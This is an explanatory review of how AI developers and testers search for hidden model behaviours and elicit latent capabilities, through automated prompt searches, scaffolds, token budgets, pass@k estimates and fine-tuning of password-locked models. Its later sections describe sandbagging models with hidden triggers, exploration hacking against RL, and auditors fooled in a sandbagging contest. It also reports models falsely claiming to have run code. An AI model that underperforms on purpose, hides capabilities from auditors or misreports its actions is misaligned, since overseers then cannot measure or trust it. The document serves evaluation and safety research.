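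Even after 5,000 rounds, about 20% of GPT-4o's proposals still passed the novelty filter, so the search had not run out of new tasks. But the filter only compares a task with the archive, so a task can pass even if nobody needs to know the result. One of Sonnet's tasks was to design a language for an underwater species that communicates by echolocation. The task is new, but it is hard to say what a correct answer would be or what a developer should do about one. Each task was also a single exchange of text, so this version of the search could not have found Mythos Preview's exploits, which took long stretches of work with software tools.

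### Searching for prompts that trigger a behaviour

Other searches begin with a behaviour and look for prompts that trigger it. They mostly concern propensity, because few people doubt that the model could produce the behaviour, and the question is usually whether it ever does. The practical difficulty is the same as in searching for a hidden capability.

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) uses RL to train a model for this job. The investigator writes a prompt, the target model responds, and training rewards the investigator when the response meets a stated criterion. The criterion may be an exact string or a looser description of a behaviour, and the trained investigators succeeded more than 80% of the time with both. Anthropic's tool Bloom also starts from a behaviour the tester describes, then generates varied scenarios to measure how often it appears.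 Both tools can find unknown triggers, but only for a behaviour that someone has already specified.

In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly, covering categories such as harm to users, misinformation, and models' false claims about their own actions. They tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. One of their methods was an evolutionary search, which varies a set of prompts, keeps the ones that bring the model closest to the target behaviour, and repeats. The other was to generate and test prompts in bulk.

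Chowdhury and colleagues found more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour and published over 175,000 annotated transcripts. Some of the behaviours were fairly harmless, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash answering an English question about a moral dilemma in Russian. Others were dangerous, such as a Qwen model encouraging suicide in a user worried about the cost of medical care. When the researchers sampled new responses to the same prompts, some behaviours appeared about 1% of the time and others consistently. The researchers don't yet have good explanations for the Russian answer or the encouragement of suicide.

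The judge that decides whether a response counts must be developed carefully, because a search that keeps high-scoring responses will also keep those the judge scores highly by mistake. An early judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as self-harm. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore had people label the responses the search found, used a language model to revise the judge's instructions where its labels differed from the human labels, and repeated this until the two sets of labels consistently matched.

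Even a large search can fail to find the behaviour it is looking for. Chowdhury and colleagues found prompts that led a Qwen model to claim it had run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) rechecked the finding about running code with fine-tuning in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*.

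Making many attempts doesn't guarantee variety. In *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, Shelar and Desell (2026) point out that evolutionary searches often converge on a small family of high-scoring prompts. They divide the prompts into separate species so that one successful kind doesn't crowd out the rest.

Searching for extremes has a different drawback, which is that it favours flaws triggered by very unusual input. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method called RareTrap, whose prompts were short, unreadable strings of characters from several scripts. The models often wrote that the text made no sense and even mentioned asking for clarification, but then kept writing, sometimes repeating themselves until they hit the length limit. A developer may want to fix this flaw, but a search that ranks its finds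 by how extreme they are will put cases like this near the top, however unusual the input. Chowdhury and colleagues had a model rank their finds by how surprising or potentially dangerous they were, which is better for a developer with limited time, though it relies on the model's assessment of danger.

### How many of the finds are real

Searches can also report patterns that don't exist. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had language models look for patterns in other models. They distinguish a pattern, a claim about how a model responds to a whole class of inputs, from a single striking example. In one task, the searching model had to find dishes for which the target model writes a longer recipe in French than in English. In another, it had to find prompts that make an image generator produce cats of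 a particular colour more often.

Madras and colleagues compared several strategies, from asking the target about itself to using an agent that kept a research log and adapted its questions. None of the strategies included a statistical test. The researchers then checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries. The false discovery rate, the expected share of reported patterns that are false, ranged from about 0.4 for the best strategy to about 0.95 for the worst.

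Their first remedy spends half of the queries on searching and the other half on testing what the search found. Each pattern gets a score for the evidence in its favour, constructed so that a false pattern scores no more than 1 on average. To keep the false discovery rate below α when the search may report up to K patterns, the tester accepts the largest group of k top-scoring patterns in which every score is at least

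K / (k · α)

With K = 100 and α = 0.1, a pattern accepted on its own needs a score of 1,000, but ten patterns accepted together need only 100 each. These required scores rise with K, the number of patterns the search is allowed to report.

This brought false discoveries down to around the 10% target but also reduced true ones by 36% on average for the same number of queries. A second method, DISCO, sets K to the number of patterns the search tested instead of fixing it in advance, and found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same guarantee.

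Losing a third of the true finds may be acceptable in a reliable catalogue of a model's habits, but not for a developer looking for dangerous capabilities, who would usually rather investigate some false alarms than miss something real. Capabilities also need less of this statistical analysis, because one verified success is enough proof, as with the software flaws Mythos Preview found.

Madras and colleagues could count the true patterns that each method found, but not the share it missed, because nobody can list all the true patterns. This leaves each method's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect, ill-defined.

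### What finding nothing means

This makes it hard to interpret a search that finds nothing, such as the one for prompts that would make the Qwen model recommend hard drugs. If each attempt were an independent draw from the prompts that real users send, the chance of never seeing a behaviour in n attempts would be (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that the behaviour occurs on each attempt. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A million failures would then make any rate above three in a million unlikely, though a model that handles a billion conversations could still produce 3,000 cases. But search prompts target the behaviour, which makes failure more informative, and they tend to resemble each other, which makes it less informative. There is no obvious way to weigh these effects against each other.

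Testers can get around this by hiding something themselves and counting how often a searcher finds it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with planted behaviours of 14 kinds, such as inventing citations. Researchers use the term "model organisms" for models deliberately given a known hidden property. An AI investigator tries to work out what each model is hiding, making 16 attempts with each set of tools. One of the tools has the target model write the user's side of a conversation, which may reveal things that training taught it to hide when answering as the assistant. A searcher that does well on *AuditBench* could still be poor at finding something nobody has thought of, because people thought of all 14 kinds of behaviour.

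Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, measured coverage by brute force on a much smaller problem. They generated 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a model with only 0.8 billion parameters, which gave them a billion responses. They then labelled the responses for seven behaviours that a simple text search can detect, such as swearing or using a Chinese character. This showed them how often each behaviour occurs and what forms it takes. If the model gives response y with probability p(y), and shows behaviour S with total probability p(S), an ideal method would return each response that shows the behaviour with probability

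p(y) / p(S)

Xun and colleagues scored methods on coverage, which falls when a method misses responses the model gives, and on realism, which falls when the method returns responses the model would almost never give. Ordinary sampling scores perfectly on both but needs 1/p(S) responses for each example, or 100,000 for a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses.

None of the shortcuts Xun and colleagues tried was accurate while using little compute. Instructing the model to show the behaviour took little compute, but searching for a better instruction stopped helping after about 100,000 runs of the model. Fine-tuning on genuine examples kept improving with more runs, but needed about a million to catch up. They also tried two behaviours from WeirdChat, with longer responses and a language model as judge. Every method did worse on these, even though the behaviours were not especially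 rare, appearing in two to nine of every 10,000 responses from the small model.

This was also a much easier problem than searching for unlisted capabilities, since every method started with both the prompt and the behaviour. If sampling the forms of one known behaviour still takes this many resources, a developer shouldn't expect a trustworthy measure of coverage for a search over all prompts and behaviours soon.

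Real users try things that no tester would think of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for problems in past ChatGPT conversations. Where users' settings allow it, reasoning models read these conversations and pick out those in which the user's mood got worse, which are about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. The reasoning models then work out what went wrong, without a list of faults to look for. They found cases in which ChatGPT promised to keep working in the background, which it could not do, and one in which it wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted all of a user's data. More capable reasoning models detected problems more accurately.

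This kind of search depends on users being unhappy, so it can miss users who are satisfied with the expert help they got with something harmful. Sheahan describes a case in which ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The system flagged the conversation only because the user had written to the other person about being in distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

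## Eliciting capabilities with prompts, tools and repeated attempts

A model's score on any task depends on the set-up as well as the model. Testers can change many parts of the set-up without changing the model's weights, and any of these changes may reveal skill that an earlier test missed.

### What a tester can change

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. A tester can write clearer instructions or add a few solved examples (few-shot prompting). Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to work through a problem step by step, often helps too, because the model can then build on its own intermediate results. Reasoning models do this by default, and testers control how many tokens they can use for it. More reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per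 call to the model, the length at which accuracy on a set of very hard academic questions reportedly peaks.

Tools such as a command line, a web browser or a file editor can make up for a model's weaknesses. A model that is unreliable at long multiplication can write and run a line of Python to get the right answer.

To use tools over many steps, a model needs a scaffold, which is a program that carries out each action the model requests, returns the result and prompts the model for the next one. ReAct is a simple loop of this kind. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, uses a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe in its evaluations (METR, *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, 2026). Before every step, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and another group of copies rates the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated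 action.

The scaffold also manages the model's memory. The text of a long task eventually exceeds the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, so many scaffolds replace older steps with a summary. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared scaffolds using results from 18 models, also count ready-made guides to particular kinds of task and rules for when to call other models as parts of a scaffold.

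Lastly, a tester can allow more attempts, either by letting the model submit several answers in one run or by starting again from scratch.

When generous help barely improves a model's performance, the model itself is more likely to be the limit. Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play Earthborne Rangers, a strategy card game, and then gave them every piece of tactical advice an experienced player could think of. The advice helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives, and all three stayed well below the expert human score of 20.

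### Helpful-only models

A tester who asks a released model to run a disinformation campaign will probably get a refusal. The refusal is evidence about the model's propensity, but the tester still doesn't know whether the model has the skill. METR (2024) classes refusals as spurious failures in its elicitation guidelines because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. Developers therefore run many dangerous-capability tests on a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply without the usual refusals. Its weights differ somewhat from those of the released model, and outside testers can't use it unless the developer gives them access.

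The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 shows why both the fully trained and helpful-only versions of a model are worth testing. When Anthropic tested whether the model could run a harmful influence campaign, the fully trained version refused, and the helpful-only version fell well short of the skill needed to run one autonomously. The first result alone would have shown that the safeguards worked, but not whether the model had a dangerous capability without them. For the same reason, testing Claude Fable 5 with its security filters on would underestimate what the underlying model can do.

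Even a helpful-only model could hold back in less obvious ways. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, quotes Anthropic's description of a check for this. The company randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, covering two partly trained snapshots, the final model and a helpful-only snapshot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. This should catch crude sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but a model that failed believably and wrote nothing about its reasons might pass.

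### One success in many attempts

Testers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The tester doesn't know p, so they run n attempts and count c successes. The obvious next step is to put c/n into the formula in place of p, but this gives an answer that is too low on average. The curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the answer by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it. A better formula corrects this bias:

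estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The tester ran n attempts, and the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k of those attempts that contain only failures. Each group is a fair sample of k independent attempts, so the average over all the groups is right in expectation.

Suppose a model solves a task once in 200 attempts. Its estimated pass@1 is 0.5%. Its estimated pass@50 is 25%, because a quarter of all groups of 50 include the one success, whereas the simpler method gives only 22%. The better formula works only up to k = n, since nobody can draw 256 attempts from 200. For pass@256, the tester has to assume that the true success rate is 0.5% and extrapolate:

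1 − (1 − 0.005)^256 ≈ 72%

A model that failed 199 times out of 200 would probably succeed at least once for someone who tried 256 times, with an estimated probability (pass@256) of 72%. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single success. A 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%, which puts pass@256 anywhere between 3% and more than 99%.

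Only the larger number matters to someone who needs a single success, loses little by failing, and can recognise a success. People looking for software flaws are often in this position. In the thousand runs on OpenBSD, for example, most failures used only some of Anthropic's computing time. Pass@1 is much more relevant to an attacker whose failed attempts alert the defenders, or to a patient who will get only one answer.

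Someone who makes 256 attempts at a question won't know which answer to use unless they can recognise a correct one. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of academic questions. This raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when they weren't.

Even the 9.3 points came from generous scoring, which gave credit if any of the answers was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, where models sometimes found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. For exploits and formal proofs, a computer can check the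 answers.

### How much the set-up adds

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked for a common unit in which to compare these improvements. Their answer was the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute would have bought the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach that score, the gain is

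C′ / C

Davidson and colleagues could usually establish only a minimum for the gain from a technique. For example, if a small model using the technique beats a model that lacks it but took 20 times as much compute to train, the technique improves performance by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would.

Davidson and colleagues estimated that few-shot prompting improved performance on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, by as much as a more than 26-fold increase in training compute would, though the gain was smaller on other benchmarks. Chain-of-thought prompting had an estimated gain equivalent to more than 9 times the training compute on many benchmarks, at about ten times the running cost. One agent scaffold had an estimated gain of more than 10 times on a programming test but cost about 80 times as much to run. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their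 own and had little confidence in any single estimate. A large gain on one benchmark is also less valuable than the same multiple of training compute, which tends to improve performance on many tasks at once.

More recent studies report how scores change with the budget. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than evaluators usually allow, along with summaries of earlier steps so they could keep working. The table shows the average gain over the usual limit, or over the highest published limit where these varied.

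| Benchmark | Usual token limit | New limit | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

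The two largest gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were small mostly because the usual token limits were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from a lower limit and reports that raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench's usual limit, by contrast, is tiny, but a much larger one still made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

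Security tasks allow this kind of checking, and larger token budgets substantially improve results on them. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so the main expense was repeating runs across many tasks.

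The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI tracks models' 80% time horizon, which is the length of task they complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. On AISI's narrow security tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate for leading models from about 2 hours to about 14 and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. Forecasters who extend a trend in low-budget scores will therefore tend to underestimate later models.

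The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, because the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours. AISI also found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all attempts at the longest tasks even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could hardly raise their scores on this suite.

A tester can also split the same number of tokens across several shorter attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. At the maximum token budget, splitting the tokens raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts. Hard mathematics takes a lot of work before an attempt makes progress, and newer models seem better at using a long attempt.

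The evidence on scaffolds is more mixed. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models under three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that require searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best scaffold than with ReAct, the worst. That gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. ReAct also had a different set of tools, which may explain part of the gap. For GPT-5.5, the gap between its best and worst scaffolds was only 6 points. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

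In the data that Gundlach and colleagues analysed, switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one sometimes gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Other switches made a model less accurate, more expensive or both. The specialised scaffolds may also be fitted so closely to their benchmarks that they would help less on other tasks.

METR found no clear advantage in using two more sophisticated scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, which are programming products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. It compared them with its own general scaffolds on the length of task the models could complete, testing Claude Code against ReAct with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex against Triframe with GPT-5. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.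 Raising the limit for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

The transcripts suggest some reasons. People usually use these products interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, though there was no user. In one task with a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of them with a script that didn't print the results. A scaffold that suits programmers may therefore be a poor choice for an unattended test. To find the most a model can do, evaluators should run several scaffolds and keep the best result, as Gundlach and colleagues recommend.

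Small technical choices can change a model's score even on simple tests. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that in Epoch AI's tests, one model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, varied between 74% and 80% depending on settings such as the wording of the prompt.

### Why the gap can grow after release

A released model's weights may stay the same for years while people find better ways to use it. The developer's test result reflects the best set-up its staff found before a deadline. After release, many more people look for better prompts and build new scaffolds, and most of these improvements don't need much computing power. As methods improve, the old test result stays the same, so the elicitation gap grows. This gap is the difference between the model's measured performance and the best performance anyone could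 get from it.

Falling prices have a similar effect. If a model succeeds at a task 0.5% of the time, someone who can afford 25 attempts has about a 12% chance of at least one success. If the price of running the model falls to a tenth, the same money pays for 250 attempts, and the chance rises to about 71%. Cheaper tokens also allow longer attempts, which matter more for tasks like AISI's simulated attack on a company network. No model that AISI tested finished that attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

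Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by applying protective measures at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous. This is sensible, but the right size for the buffer is hard to determine. The effects of the scaffolds in Starace's and METR's studies ranged from almost nothing to 28 points, and a developer can't be sure in advance where in that range a new model will fall.

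### When to stop trying

Testers can always try another prompt, so they need to decide in advance how much effort is enough. The guidelines from METR start by dividing the tasks into a development set, which testers may use to improve the set-up, and a test set for the final measurement. Testers then look at why the model fails on the development set and sort the failures into three kinds:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that works almost everywhere. For example, a bug may cut off the instructions, or the model may submit an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left.
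- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept.
- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere.

Testers must fix all the spurious failures on the development set and make a serious effort to fix the real ones. They may stop when they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing. On the test set, they fix only the spurious failures. A third party can read the transcripts to check that the testers followed these rules.

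The limit of five is somewhat arbitrary, and METR described its recommendations as informed guesses that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation. The rule is still useful because it commits testers to some work before they report that a model can't do something. That work can be considerable. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its time-horizon research, and less on the others.

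A token budget needs a separate rule. McFadyen and colleagues take the improvement from the last doubling of the budget, convert it to the improvement per tenfold increase, and treat the score as having levelled off if this is below one percentage point:

growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

If a model scores 60.0% with 5 million tokens and 60.2% with 10 million, the growth is 0.2 / 0.301, or about 0.7 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so the score has levelled off. By this rule, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on AISI's narrow security tasks were still improving at the limit, so their scores are lower bounds. A level score doesn't prove that a model has reached its best, since a different scaffold might get it past the point where it is stuck.

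Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 a run, a task that a model solves once in 200 attempts costs about $2,000 per success. As the token limit rises, this cost first falls because more attempts succeed, then rises because the attempts that still fail use more tokens. In their joint study, AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the limit at which the cost is lowest. This is a good way to estimate what an attack would cost someone trying to save money, but a well-funded attacker might use many more tokens per attempt, so a worst-case test should too.

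In its guidelines, METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and recommends that another team later try to do so. An outside evaluator can struggle to make this declaration from its own evidence alone. For its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation and the model's expected capabilities.

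## Fine-tuning as a test for latent capabilities

When better prompts, more tools and extra attempts stop helping, a tester can still change the model's weights. Testers usually fine-tune the model on a few examples of a task and measure how much it improves on the remaining examples.

### How the test works

The tester collects tasks of one kind and pairs some of them with good solutions, called demonstrations. The tester then fine-tunes the model on the demonstrations and measures its score on tasks held out of training. If the score rises by more than the model could have learned from the demonstrations, the model probably had the skill already.

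Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of mathematics problems. After training on a single worked solution, it solves 60% of problems it has not seen. One solution can't contain all the algebra, geometry and probability that the other problems require, so most of that knowledge must have come from earlier training. The same jump after 100,000 worked solutions would be much weaker evidence of a latent capability, because the model could have learned the methods from them. No fixed number of demonstrations separates eliciting a capability from teaching it, though researchers have tried to measure how much information fine-tuning adds.

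The result of fine-tuning an ordinary model is hard to interpret. If the score doesn't change, the model may lack the skill, or the training may have failed to elicit it. If the score rises, the training may have elicited a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. Researchers also know of only a few natural cases in which testers failed to elicit a skill the model had, too few to study systematically. They therefore check the method on model organisms in which they have hidden a skill in a way they can reverse.

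### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues carried out the founding study of this kind in 2024, and later researchers have borrowed its design. A password-locked model learns from the answers of two other models, one strong and one weak. Its training data pairs prompts and answers according to a simple rule:

prompt alone → the weak model's answer

password + prompt + password → the strong model's answer

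The password was an innocuous sentence telling the model to read the problem carefully. Most of the prompts paired with weak answers contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, so the model had to learn the right sentence instead of responding to any odd text. After this training, the model looked like the weak one to anyone without the password.

The locked models had about 7 billion parameters and came from the DeepSeek and Mistral families. For most tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues took the weak answers from Pythia-1B, a much smaller model they had first fine-tuned to attempt the task properly. They then tried to unlock the skills without the password. The score with the password gave them a target, which testers of an ordinary model never have. The table shows the four main tasks.

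| Task | Number of problems | Source of good demonstrations | Demonstrations needed to recover most of the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | GPT-4 | Often one |
| School competition mathematics | 12,500 | GPT-4 | Often one |
| Explaining the bug in a program | 3,726 | Reference explanations | Few, but scores stayed below the target |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Answer key | A few hundred |

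For the three tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations worked hardly any better than four. A long answer gives the model a lot to imitate, whereas a multiple-choice answer is one letter, which carries little information and is easy to memorise. On the multiple-choice task, the locked model had learned to answer badly even when the prompt contained a correctly solved example. Few-shot prompting could therefore have missed the skill, but fine-tuning usually recovered it.

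The shortfall on explaining bugs seems to come from the demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues had used a form of RL to train the strong model for this task, which made it better than a model that only imitates the reference explanations. When they used the strong model's own explanations as demonstrations, the locked model came very close to the target. Testers of an ordinary model wouldn't have those explanations, because writing them requires the skill the testers are trying to find.

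Poor demonstrations were a bigger problem. Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an early open model from Meta that was often wrong. The locked models then outperformed Llama 7B but often fell far short of their performance with the password, and adding more demonstrations did not close the gap. This weakens an evaluation that Anthropic published in 2024, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude to elicit dangerous skills from Claude 3. If Claude 3 was much better than its predecessor at those tasks, the training may have kept it from showing its full ability.

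### Unlocking one skill with another

A tester may have good demonstrations only for easy or harmless problems. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on 512 demonstrations from one area and measured the effect on others. In mathematics, training on one category or difficulty level unlocked the rest completely. A model locked on both programming and mathematics also recovered its ability in one after training on the other. For multiple-choice questions, the result depended on the subject.

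More surprisingly, unlocking one area carried over to others even when each had its own password. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the general difference between right and wrong answers is more prominent inside the model than the difference within a single subject, such as biology. Training that favours right answers in one subject would then favour them in every subject. They also found it harder to lock a model cleanly with several passwords, particularly when the areas were difficult to tell apart, so these locks were weaker to begin with.

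### When the tester can grade but not demonstrate

When nobody can write a good solution but people or software can recognise one, the tester can use reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding the locked model for correct answers. The simplest version in the study was expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the model attempted 640 problems and was then fine-tuned on its best 64 answers.

This works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. If it gets 5% of problems right, the first round gives about 32 correct answers, half of the 64 that the tester keeps. Training on this mixture makes correct answers more common in the next round. If the model gets one problem in a million right, the chance of getting even one correct answer across all 50 rounds is only about 3%, so there would probably be nothing to reinforce.

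RL recovered most of the hidden skill at writing programs and explaining bugs, but it did much worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B. Pythia-1B is so bad at mathematics that the locked model rarely produced a good solution. RL also failed when the default behaviour was to produce random tokens. Fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations before applying RL often gave good results in fewer steps, which is useful because mediocre demonstrations are much easier to get.

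The grading also has to be right. In one variation, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored programs for quality instead of giving them a pass or fail. The model improved faster at first, but the programs eventually got worse because the highest-scoring ones were not always correct.

### How realistic the lock is

Fine-tuning that recovers skills in password-locked models won't necessarily do so in models whose skills are hidden for other reasons. A password is a very simple trigger, and password-locked models are trained directly on the hidden skill, with thousands of good answers. A skill picked up incidentally in pretraining may be less prominent and take more training to bring out.

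Fine-tuning tends to make shallow changes that more fine-tuning can undo, so a lock added at the end of training may be unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this concern on tiny models of 18 million parameters, trained to apply sequences of simple functions to four numbers. Some models learned the password rule from the start, while others learned the task first and the rule later. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock. That is still a small number of demonstrations, but the models and their task were far simpler than language models and the tasks they perform.

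Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's own answers. Scores rose a little on two of the four tasks, although these demonstrations were no better than what the locked models already produced. The effect is too small to explain the main results, but it suggests that some of the recovery comes from disturbing the lock rather than from the content of the demonstrations.

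In their post about the study, Roger and Greenblatt are more optimistic about demonstrations than about RL. They expect that 100 ideal demonstrations would close 95% of the gap on a narrow kind of task, even for a model that was deliberately sandbagging. RL could be less effective on such a model because it can reinforce only behavior the model produces, and the model could avoid ever attempting something it knows how to do, a strategy known as exploration hacking. A sandbagging model might also influence how its training carries over to other tasks, which a password-locked model has no reason to do.

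Roger and Greenblatt also point out that the study provides little evidence about dishonest developers. A company that wanted to conceal a capability from auditors could probably rig the fine-tuning test as well.

### Fine-tuning against other methods

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared methods directly in *The Elicitation Game*. They used ordinary password-locked models and a second kind they designed to be harder to unlock. Besides prompting and fine-tuning, they tried activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden skill in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the harder kind. Combining methods helped, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever testers have the access to do it.

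These comparisons use tasks where the researchers know a skill is hidden, which an auditor usually doesn't know. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), by researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a contest closer to an auditor's position. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging, and on which tests. Two of the models, code-named Cedar and Oak, performed like a weaker model unless their input contained a trigger. Cedar did this on many tests and Oak only on hacking exercises. The red team also gave some of the models harmless odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

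The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also fine-tune the models. For comparison, it had a small model that it knew was honest. The table shows the probability the team assigned to each model sandbagging. A verdict counted as correct if this probability was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for an honest model.

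| Model | Truth | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one of its five verdicts right in the first phase and two in the second. Before fine-tuning, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Prompting had misled the team. It had tried solved examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses, expecting them to improve sandbagging models more than honest ones. Many prompts improved the honest models at least as much, and Cedar improved less than Yew.

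Measurements of internal activity did better. They pointed to deception in Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to harmless double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Fine-tuning changed the conclusion about Cedar. For each test, the blue team took one correct solution from a stronger Claude model, trained Cedar on it repeatedly, and measured Cedar's score on the whole test. The score rose above the level Cedar reached with its trigger, and the increase was generally largest on the tests where Cedar had been holding back most.

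The blue team ran out of time before it could do the same for Oak on the hacking exercises. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. One correct demonstration was therefore enough to elicit the hidden capabilities of both sandbagging models, though the test on Oak was no longer blind.

Oak also shows the limits of transfer. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score by 17 points on the hacking exercises and 41 points on tic-tac-toe, but training Oak on a reasoning problem raised its reasoning score by 7 points and did not improve its hacking. In the study by Greenblatt and colleagues, the models were holding back in the areas used to unlock them. Oak was not holding back on reasoning, so the training had nothing to unlock. A tester who has demonstrations only for harmless tasks would therefore probably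 miss a model that holds back only on dangerous ones.

Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help either. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the sandbagging models' scores on other tasks generally got worse. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had found that this kind of training could work. They often used training data much closer to the tests, which may explain the difference. The failure here supports the worry that even a helpful-only model may underperform.

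### Why honest models improve too

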